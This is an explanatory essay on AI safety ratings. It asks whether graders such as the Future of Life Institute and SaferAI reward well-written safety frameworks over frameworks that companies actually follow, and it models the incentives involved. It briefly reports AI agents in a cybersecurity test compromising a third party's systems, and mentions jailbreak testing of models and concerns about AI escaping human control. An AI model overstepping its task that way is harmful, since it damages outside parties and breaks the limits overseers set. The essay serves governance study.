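# Do AI safety ratings reward well-written frameworks over well-followed ones?

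## What is being rated when an AI company is graded on safety?

An AI safety rating is a score or grade that an outside organisation gives an AI developer for how it manages the dangers of its systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Other groups, such as the French nonprofit SaferAI, also publish ratings.

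A reporter can put a letter grade in a headline, and job candidates, corporate customers, investors and legislators can use one to compare companies without reading long technical policies that most of them could not judge unaided. Many AI companies want to look responsible, so a poor public grade could push a company to improve whatever the grader looked at. This is part of the case made in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes criteria for such grades. Much of what graders look at is text that the companies have written about themselves, and the central text is the safety framework.

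### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Safety frameworks usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control.

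*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* says that frameworks typically have four parts. Risk identification covers which threats worry the company and at what point a risk would become unacceptable. Risk assessment covers the tests the company will run to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. Risk mitigation lists the safeguards for each level of ability and any "red lines" at which the company will stop. Risk governance covers who checks that staff follow the policy and who keeps it up to date.

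These parts are usually joined by an if-then commitment, a promise to take a certain step if a model turns out to have a certain ability. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has one for cybersecurity. If a model reaches a threshold that OpenAI calls Critical, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches the threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. An internal committee recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

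For sixteen months no OpenAI model triggered this clause. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in an unreleased model, Astra. It said it was tightening security and pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. By 1 September, it had reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and that its safeguards were now good enough. It released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

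### How frameworks spread

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Anthropic hoped to start what it called a race to the top, in which rivals would feel pressure to adopt similar policies. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

At a summit in Seoul that same month, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu AI in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next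 summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. In the extreme case, each promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number had more than doubled within the year. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories, so the other six signatories had missed the deadline by most of a year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI among those with no framework, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish one. California,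 New York and the European Union have begun to legally require some developers to have frameworks.

The twelve documents in METR's comparison differ a good deal. All of them cover safeguards for releasing a model and some form of accountability. Nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development, although every signatory at Seoul had promised to do both if necessary.

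Safety frameworks also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and the summer of 2026, five of them from 2026. The largest revision, version 3.0 of February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A rater checking whether Anthropic follows its framework therefore has to decide which version to use, and as of what date.

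### Text, adherence, adequacy and outcomes

A safety grade could refer to any of four things, and people who quote it may not notice which one.

The text is the easiest to examine because it takes only careful reading. A grader can check whether a framework covers the main risks, whether its thresholds are specific enough to test, whether it names the person responsible, and whether the company has bound itself or only described what it might do. METR quotes xAI's framework as outlining thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize". This discretionary wording leaves xAI free not to act, so nobody can later show that it broke its word. METR's counts of halting conditions are another example of what a grader can learn from the text.

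Adherence is whether the company does what its framework commits it to do. Desk research is not enough to judge this, as the Astra episode shows. Under the wording of April 2025, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified a Critical standard of safeguards. The company has reported pauses and delays, and has also reported that it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. That sequence may well satisfy the clause. To be sure, one would need to know when OpenAI settled the Critical standard and what work on the model went on before then, and neither of its announcements gives the dates. Nearly everything outsiders know about the episode comes from OpenAI.

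Even insiders may find it hard to tell whether a company has followed its framework, because the condition that triggers a safeguard can be as unclear as the safeguard itself. Anthropic (2026) wrote that fixed capability levels proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases as a precaution. A company under commercial pressure could instead decide that the same results did not trigger the safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy was that costly consequences had given the company an incentive not to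 declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

Adequacy is whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. A company can do everything it promised and still fall short because it tested for the wrong thing or set the threshold too high. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* separates adequacy from adherence by defining a framework's effectiveness as how far it would contain risk "if adhered to". The companies at Seoul drew the same distinction in the last of their eight commitments, where they agreed to explain what part outsiders play in assessing both the adequacy of each framework and the company's adherence to it (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, unofficial copy from AGORA, 2024).

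Judging whether safety measures are adequate often takes more technical knowledge than anyone has. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, a clear improvement on an earlier model's 59 percent. Whether that is enough for a model that can break into well-defended systems is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI made that judgment itself. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that regulators and operators use in aviation and nuclear power. Without such a limit, there is no agreed standard for deciding whether 91.5 percent is enough.

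Outcomes, such as accidents, attacks, deaths or their absence, are what everyone ultimately cares about, but they are a poor basis for rating a company's safety. Catastrophes on the scale that frameworks address are so rare that a careless company and a careful one will usually both have had none. Smaller events provide some information. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents running a cybersecurity test compromised a third party's systems, and the company then paused some of its training for two weeks to harden its infrastructure. But outcomes depend on luck, attackers' skill and other developers' conduct as well as the company's own care.

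### What a reader of documents cannot tell apart

Leaving aside adequacy and outcomes, a framework can be well or poorly written and well or poorly followed, which gives four combinations. "Well written" here means that the commitments are specific, cover the main risks and bind the company. "Well followed" means that the company does what it committed to do.

| | Well followed | Badly followed |
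|---|---|---|
| Well written | The company makes specific, binding commitments and keeps them. | The company makes specific, binding commitments and breaks or neglects them. |
| Badly written | The company makes few or vague commitments and keeps them. | The company makes few or vague commitments and neglects even those. |

Someone who has only a company's documents can tell which row it belongs in, but not which column. A strong framework reads the same whether it governs daily work or is ignored. In the bottom row, a thin policy may belong to a company that does the little it promised, one that doesn't, or one whose engineers are far more careful than the policy requires, and a reader can't tell which from the policy alone.

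Commitments to publish are a partial exception, because anyone can check whether a document has appeared. Anthropic, for example, now commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so a missing report would be obvious. These reports, like the system cards that developers publish to describe new models' abilities, tests and safeguards, also include some account of what the company did, but the company writes that account itself. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's new reports but observe that they rest largely on self-reporting. If a company promises to run a test properly, or to stop a training run inside its own data centres, the public has no evidence of whether it did so unless someone at the company describes it. Bengio and colleagues found that checks by outsiders remain limited because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce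 and no standard external audit exists.

Critics of ratings worry about the top right cell. A company may be there for either of two reasons, which look alike from outside. It may be safety-washing, which means presenting its safety efforts as better than they are. Or it may have written a demanding policy in good faith and then found that it lacks the staff or time to carry it out, or that the policy requires something nobody yet knows how to do.

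Anthropic's revision of February 2026 shows that informed judges can disagree about which cell is better. The company removed its promise to pause, which moved its text towards the bottom row. The Future of Life Institute recommended that it reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. Williams and Freund were also troubled at first, and thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They later saw it more favourably, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company will not follow in practice. If they are right about the pause, the revision made the text worse but brought it closer to how the company would behave, and a rating based on text alone would have marked Anthropic down for it.

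In the same edition of its index, the institute warned that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged so far from their companies' conduct that stated commitments had become "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

A company with a poor grade can try to improve it by writing a better framework (moving up the table) or by following its framework more closely (moving left). Writing a better framework takes people who can draft a good policy. Following it can mean a late product launch or a paused training run, and a grader who works from documents may never see the difference. The question is whether such ratings give companies a reason to write better frameworks without following them, and whether any companies have responded that way.

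## What do the existing ratings score, and what can they see of practice?

People who rate AI companies have three kinds of material to work with: what a company promises to do, what it reports having done, and what somebody outside the company has managed to observe, usually by testing a product or investigating an incident. A rating that uses only promises lies at one end of a line, and a rating that uses only outside observation lies at the other. Most fall somewhere between, and several change position from one indicator to the next. (An indicator is a single item that a rater scores, such as whether the company names an executive responsible for risk.)

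### Ratings of written policies

The simplest method is to compare a company's policies with a list of good practices and count the matches. On 27 October 2023, the British government published a list of 42 practices for developers of advanced AI. At its request, six leading companies published their safety policies the same day. For a rapid review on the website of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had fifteen researchers compare the policies with the list. A company earned two points for a practice it met, one for a practice it might have met, and none otherwise. Anthropic scored 82 percent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48.

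Some of the lost points are weak evidence of how the companies worked. Anthropic lost marks on vetting training data because it did not describe how it vets its datasets in general. It seems to have thought the government was asking only about users' data. Google DeepMind and OpenAI lost marks because they were still preparing their policies on dangerous capabilities. The scorers had only the published answers, so they could not tell whether these companies had good internal procedures on these points or none. By contrast, every company met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers suspected the government had worded too loosely.

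SaferAI has since done the same kind of reading in far more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (the safeguards) and risk governance. These roughly match the four usual parts of a framework.

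Each criterion has a checklist. For risk tolerance, for example, scorers look for a clear statement of the most risk the company is willing to accept in each area, which can be a number of deaths, an amount of economic damage or a described scenario. They give each criterion a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A framework gets 0 if it never mentions the subject, 10 if it barely mentions it, and 50 if it covers it decently but leaves important gaps. SaferAI then averages the marks, weighting each criterion by how much it thinks that criterion matters.

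SaferAI scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and for each of the 780 scores it publishes its reasoning, the relevant quotations and suggested improvements. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable evaluators could disagree about where to draw the line between a partly and a moderately addressed criterion. But a reader who doubts a score can look up the passage behind it, which most ratings don't allow.

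Discretionary language such as "we may consider" earns a company less credit than "we will". Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework should let staff, regulators and the public examine a company's plans before a danger arrives, and a plan full of "may" gives them less to examine. For some criteria, they let a company with loose promises earn credit by providing for outside audits, because an auditor could check what the company does. SaferAI's scorers, however, see only the passage about auditing, not an audit itself.

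The twelve companies' scores are low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic leads with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 (an AI company in the United Arab Emirates) with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere is last with 8. Every company scores below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Seven score zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic documents a position resembling an executive risk officer. The scores are low partly because of the standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They compare policies that are a few years old at most with those of industries that have had decades to develop theirs.

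SaferAI, which wrote the rating criteria, discloses that it also contributed to the writing of G42's framework, which ranks third. The ranking leaves out companies without a framework, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, so Cohere is last only among companies that published one.

The scores also reflect the policies at one point in time. SaferAI read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, because version 3.0 came out after the assessment closed. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

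### Why SaferAI stopped reading everything else

SaferAI's method used to be broader. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which introduced its first rating, presented the system as a way to grade developers' "implementation of adequate AI risk management" out of five. In that first round, in 2024, the raters used all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers. For the later study, they used only the frameworks.

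Stelling and colleagues give three reasons. First, a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a system card or a paper may describe something the company did once. Their example is that Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of failures to look for. If the current framework does not mention the practice, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it. Second, companies publish very different amounts, so a rater who reads everything may favour the large companies. Third, system cards differ so much in depth, even between models from the same company, that they are hard to score consistently.

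These are good reasons if the aim is to compare commitments fairly. But SaferAI set aside the documents in which companies describe what they have done, so its ratings now depend more on the text of the frameworks. Its description of a 75 percent score still includes the phrase "Implementation appears thorough", although scorers who read only a framework can judge only how thoroughly the company describes a practice. Someone who saw the scale without the chapter on method could easily think that SaferAI had checked the implementation.

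Stelling and colleagues write that because they take frameworks at face value, they may underrate companies with strong internal practices and sparse documents, and may "overrate Providers with detailed commitments and poor follow-through". They add that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent auditing. They also warn that they score whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. For example, a company can earn marks for promising an outside audit and then hire a weak auditor.

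### Ratings of what companies say they did

A rater can get closer to measuring practice by asking what a company has done about a particular promise. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the companies had kept them. The researchers used the original wording to divide the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats and whether it reports the limitations of its models. A company got a point for each indicator supported by enough evidence in its own public documents up to the end of 2024.

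The average was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 and Apple lowest with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places.

Of the ratings discussed here, this one comes closest to measuring adherence, though to an older set of promises and not the companies' own frameworks. Its weakness is its evidence, because Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They point out that "companies themselves control their scores" by choosing what to publish, and they consider this fair in a sense, since every company could have disclosed more. But a company can score zero either because it didn't do what it promised or because it did and didn't disclose it.

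The sixteen companies averaged 17 percent on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and eleven of them scored zero. The average shows how little the public knows about the companies' security, but it is close to useless as a measure of how well they guard their models. Some may well have had poor security. Others had an obvious reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves, who could run a copied model without the developer's safeguards. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues argue that companies can probably disclose some more information without harming their security, which is likely true. They also note that the commitment suits some signatories badly, because those companies mostly do not develop models.

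The Future of Life Institute leaves the security of model weights out of its index because companies rarely disclose what they invest in it. The institute looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks that their models create. A company that discloses nothing about the security of its weights gets a zero from Wang and colleagues and no score on the subject from the institute, and neither result shows whether the weights are safe.

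AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, who also worked on the Cambridge review, covered a wider range of safety practices than the frameworks do. Stein-Perlman last updated it on 15 September 2025, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. The Future of Life Institute still uses the site's record of companies' published safety research, adding newer papers and companies that the site did not cover. Published research is unusually solid evidence because anyone can read a paper and judge it, but it is only loosely related to whether a company follows its framework. A company can have an excellent research group and still release a model before finishing the tests that its framework requires.

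### The AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index has 37 indicators in six domains. For each company, the institute's staff compiled evidence up to 3 June 2026 into grading sheets, drawing on system cards, policies, research papers, benchmark results, interviews with executives and news reports. They also sent companies a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing policies and three about how the company uses its models internally. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in earlier editions.

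Seven outside experts then grade the evidence. They include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise and gives every company one letter grade per domain. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer can treat one as decisive and nearly ignore another. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get the overall grade. The ten indicators on information sharing therefore together count as much as the four on safety frameworks.

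This procedure lets an expert respond to something a checklist would miss. It is also harder to inspect than SaferAI's. Readers can see the evidence, the letter grade and some of the reviewers' comments, but the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and no formula connects the indicators to the letter grade.

The six domains sit at quite different points between text and conduct.

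**Safety Frameworks** is the domain that relies most on written documents. The institute uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and draws on much of SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers assign the grades. Anthropic got a B-, the highest grade, and xAI got a D. Of the four companies with no framework, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, while Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, helped slightly by having dedicated safety teams. The institute also gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments and may direct their efforts towards government rules and standards instead. A rater who read only voluntary policies could conclude that these companies take less care when the difference comes from the legal system.

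**Governance and Accountability** combines documents with a record of events. Two of its four indicators concern the text of a company's whistleblowing policy, and another concerns how the company has treated employees who raised concerns. Reviewers could therefore compare policy with practice, and they found the two inconsistent at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. The contrast was sharpest at Meta, whose policy scored reasonably well even though the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. Readers of safety frameworks would like to make the same kind of comparison. It was possible here because employees had spoken out and reporters had followed up, but a skipped safety test has fewer witnesses.

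**Information Sharing** is a special case because reviewers are grading publication itself. Anyone can check whether a company has released its system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation begins) or signed the European Union's code of practice. One of the ten indicators is whether the company replied to the institute's own survey. The domain also covers how companies have engaged with proposed laws, which reviewers can judge from testimony and public statements. They found, for example, that OpenAI had backtracked on legislation in Illinois within a month.

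**Existential Safety** covers whether a company could control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The evidence ranges from strategy documents to published research, and no company scored above a D+.

**Risk Assessment** covers tests for dangerous abilities, and the institute says it focuses on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". However, the main evidence that a company has run such a test, for example on whether a model helps with biological weapons, is the company's own system card, so reviewers are grading the company's account of its testing. Outside testers could confirm that account, but the reviewers found that almost no company obtains genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay their outside testers.

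Company reports can still reveal facts that reflect badly on the company. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how external testing related to internal use of a model, and it said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then criticised OpenAI for leaving that period largely unassessed. It could not make the same specific criticism of the other developers because they had not disclosed this information.

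**Current Harms** is the domain that comes closest to measuring observed conduct, and a company's description of itself counts for relatively little in it. The institute describes it as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Four of the nine indicators are results on benchmarks that outside researchers maintain, and another is the record of serious incidents. xAI failed the domain, with reviewers citing reports that people had used its Grok model to generate sexual images of minors on a large scale.

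But this domain mostly covers different dangers from those in safety frameworks. Benchmarks measure qualities such as resistance to misuse and honesty under pressure, and the incidents include suicides, privacy failures and the military use of AI. A developer could do well on all of that and still ignore a clause in its framework requiring it to stop training. Even for present-day harm, one reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment", and the institute advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor.

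The institute writes in its section on limitations that it cannot independently verify individual company claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also says that outsiders find it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Both limitations apply to most of the index, because the companies supply most of what reviewers know about testing, internal monitoring and safeguards. Outsiders supply much of the evidence in Current Harms and some in Governance and Information Sharing.

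The overall grades don't show these differences, and those grades are repeated in news reports such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's C+ averages scores based on a benchmark run at a university, the company's description of its own tests, and a close reading of its policy.

Some newer projects rely almost entirely on observed behaviour. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI describes attacking the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions to find out what it would cost to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on another project, which compares how models behave as autonomous agents and has found large differences. Such testers do not have to rely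 on the developer's claims, but they cannot learn from a finished product whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, who approved the release, or whether anyone considered a pause.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21 percent to 20. The other ratings that publish scores for both companies put Google DeepMind higher, usually by a wide margin. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The Cambridge review gave Google DeepMind 75 and Meta 48, although neither company had a framework at the time. The Summer 2026 index gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+.

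Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework explains in more detail than Google DeepMind's how a catastrophe could happen, including concrete scenarios such as an AI system breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta scores 41 percent on this kind of risk modelling, the highest of the twelve companies. It also describes in more detail how it will monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Raters who also count safety research and system cards have more they can credit to Google DeepMind.

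That explanation is probably mostly right, but it does not account for everything. A gap of one percentage point is small on a scale whose marks are 10 to 25 points apart, and a few different judgments could close it. Meta leads on three of SaferAI's four dimensions, and Google DeepMind leads on the fourth, risk treatment, by 27 percent to 20. A bigger problem for the explanation is that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also graded frameworks on the same four dimensions and preferred Google DeepMind's.

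Timing does not explain the disagreement. Both companies updated their frameworks in April 2026, after SaferAI's study, so the summer grades refer to newer texts. But in the Winter 2025 edition, which is closer in time to the frameworks SaferAI read, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+. The two groups of raters read similar texts and ranked them differently. SaferAI's scorers rated 65 items and marked down loose wording. The institute's reviewers gave each framework a single overall grade, and they may have been influenced by what they knew about the companies from the other domains.

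The effect of the choice of evidence is easier to see within the index, where the same panel graded both companies on six kinds of material in summer 2026.

| Domain | Main evidence | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | Published policies | C | C- |
| Governance and Accountability | Company structure, whistleblowing policies, treatment of staff who raise concerns | C- | D+ |
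| Existential Safety | Strategies, published research, companies' accounts of internal monitoring | D | F |
| Risk Assessment | Companies' accounts of their tests, some outside testing | C+ | D+ |
| Information Sharing | What companies publish and sign, positions on legislation | B- | D+ |
| Current Harms | Outside benchmarks, incidents, military use | C | D- |

Google DeepMind and Meta are one step apart on frameworks (C and C-), three on risk assessment, and four on both information sharing and current harms. Most of Google DeepMind's lead in the overall grade comes from evidence that SaferAI chose not to use. If the institute had graded only frameworks, Meta would have looked close behind.

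xAI is a more extreme case. SaferAI gave it 31 percent for risk modelling, second only to Meta, and its overall score of 16 percent was close to the median. The institute's reviewers acknowledged that xAI's framework had some useful threat modelling, but they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company and failed it overall. The two assessments are months apart and xAI may have changed in between. Still, nothing in SaferAI's method would have picked up a missing safety team if the framework read well.

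None of these ratings, including the broader ones, scores how closely a company follows its framework. Google DeepMind's better grades in the broader ratings reflect more informative system cards, more research and better benchmark results, along with whatever advantage a company gets from publishing a lot. That advantage was one of SaferAI's reasons for narrowing its evidence. The grades show that Google DeepMind does more safety work that outsiders can see, but not whether it follows its framework more closely than Meta does.

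### What each method can and cannot observe

None of these raters inspected a company's internal records. The table runs roughly from text to observed conduct.

| Rating | Evidence | What raters can observe | What they cannot observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge review, 2023 (Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues) | Policies that six companies published at the government's request | Whether a policy matches each of 42 recommended practices | Practices that a company left out of its answer; whether it does what it describes |
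| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | Twelve safety frameworks | How specific, complete and firm the commitments are | Whether the company keeps them; whether the promised processes are any good |
| White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Sixteen companies' own disclosures up to the end of 2024 | Whether a company has published evidence of keeping a promise | Anything the company keeps private; whether its account is accurate |
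| AI Lab Watch, to September 2025 | Public information on a range of safety practices | Published research and other visible safety work | Unpublished work; whether research affects decisions about releasing models |
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Policies, system cards, a company survey, benchmarks and news reports | Publication, benchmark results, reported incidents, some conflicts between policy and record | Whether companies' accounts of testing and safeguards are true; security of model weights |
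| Product tests such as FAR.AI's (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*) | Attacks on released models | How well a model's safeguards hold up on the day of the test | Decisions before release; models that the company uses only internally |

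## Why might grading text encourage writing rather than doing?

Raters can see most of what an AI company writes about safety but little of what it does. Economists have studied the same situation in ordinary jobs, where an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out an influential model in which rewarding one task makes people work harder and also changes how they divide their effort among all their tasks.

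Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills the tests covered and neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. A teacher could do this without being dishonest, but in 1989 one in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her pupils answers to the state test to improve her own performance rating.

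In the simplest version of the model, how burdensome the work is depends only on the worker's total effort, so an extra hour on one task makes an hour on any other harder to spare. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results, and the worker puts each hour where it earns the most. If the employer cannot measure a task, no bonus can reward it, and a bonus for any other task draws effort away from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder whose customer can measure whether the job is finished on time but not how carefully it is done. They prove that if the job is worthless without care, the customer should pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time.

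The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. Otherwise, a customer who paid a fixed price would get nothing. AI companies also have reasons to be careful apart from ratings, including employees who worry about the risks and customers who want reliable products. The incentive argument therefore has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that a rating based only on text gives a company no extra reason to follow its framework, which is almost true by definition. The strong version is that such a rating makes companies follow their frameworks less closely than they would without it. This can be true only if writing a framework and following it compete for the same resources.

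Writing and doing probably compete less in an AI company than in a classroom, because policy staff can draft a framework while engineers run the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that dividing tasks between people reduces this competition. But the same executives set both budgets, so an executive who wants a better grade by the next edition must still choose between hiring another policy writer and another tester.

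Even if no company changes its practice, a score can become less informative once companies try to raise it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Before anyone graded frameworks, a company that wrote a detailed one probably cared about the subject, so the detail was some evidence of good practice. Once detail earns a higher grade, a company that doesn't care has a reason to write the same document. Scores then rise across the industry but become a weaker guide to what each company does.

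### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a rating gives weight *w* to text and 1 − *w* to practice, each scored out of 100. An extra point for text takes the company one unit of effort. An extra point for practice takes five, because the company has to run tests, hire people and sometimes delay a product. The company wants the highest overall score it can get for its effort.

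A unit of effort spent on text adds *w* to the overall score. A unit spent on practice buys a fifth of a point and so adds (1 − *w*)/5. Practice is worth the effort only if

(1 − *w*)/5 ≥ *w*, which means *w* ≤ 1/6.

A rating that weighted text and practice equally would therefore still lead this company to work on its text first.

If raters notice good practice only half the time, a unit of effort on practice adds (1 − *w*)/10 on average, and *w* can be at most 1/11. More generally, if practice costs *k* times as much as text and raters notice a share *q* of it, the limit is *q*/(*q* + *k*). With *k* at 5, it falls quickly:

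| Share of good practice that raters notice | Highest weight on text at which practice is worth the effort |
|---|---|
| All | 1/6 |
| Half | 1/11 |
| A tenth | 1/51 |
| None | 0 |

The last row applies to any rating whose scorers read only frameworks.

The cost ratio of five is arbitrary, and the real ratio would differ from promise to promise. Naming a responsible executive takes little more effort than promising to name one, while pausing a large training run costs vastly more than promising to pause it. The example also assumes that every point of text is equally hard to gain, although a company will eventually run out of easy improvements.

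That last complication helps practice, because a company with a perfect text can only gain more points by improving its practice. Suppose text and practice count equally and the company has 200 units of effort. It spends the first 100 on perfecting its text and the other 100 on practice, which earns 20 points, so its overall score is 60. If companies are willing to keep working after the easy points are gone, a rating that leans towards text might delay better practice rather than prevent it. On SaferAI's scale, however, the best framework scores 34 percent, so no company is close to running out of text to improve.

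The example also leaves out the risk of exposure. An empty promise pays only while

gain in score > chance of detection × penalty.

If a promise adds three points to a company's score and being caught breaking it would do as much damage as losing thirty, the company gains on average from an empty promise as long as the chance of being caught is below one in ten. The damage might be bad press, the loss of employees or customers, or in some places a fine. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell model a similar choice in environmental reporting, where an activist may audit a firm and punish it for disclosing only the good news. Scrutiny does seem to matter there, as Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) identifies it as a key factor in how selectively companies disclose their environmental impacts.

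An AI company is likely to be caught if it breaks a promise to publish a document, but unlikely to be caught if it breaks a promise about internal work, such as how hard testers will try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. A company that wanted to game a rating would therefore make its empty promises about internal work.

### How much a company could gain by rewriting

By SaferAI's own figures, a company with the median score could almost triple it through wording alone. Stelling and colleagues took the highest mark that any company earned on each of their 65 criteria and combined those marks using their usual weights, which gave a "peer ceiling" of 51 percent. A company at the median of 18 percent could reach that ceiling by adopting the best wording on every criterion. It would then be 17 points ahead of Anthropic before anyone had checked its practice. Drafting the new text would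 be fairly easy, because SaferAI publishes quotations and suggested improvements with its marks, and these could serve as model answers.

Stelling and colleagues present the ceiling as good news because it shows that stronger commitments are feasible. They write that closing the gap could make the industry substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks correlate with lower risk. Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt that assumption once companies start writing for the score. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

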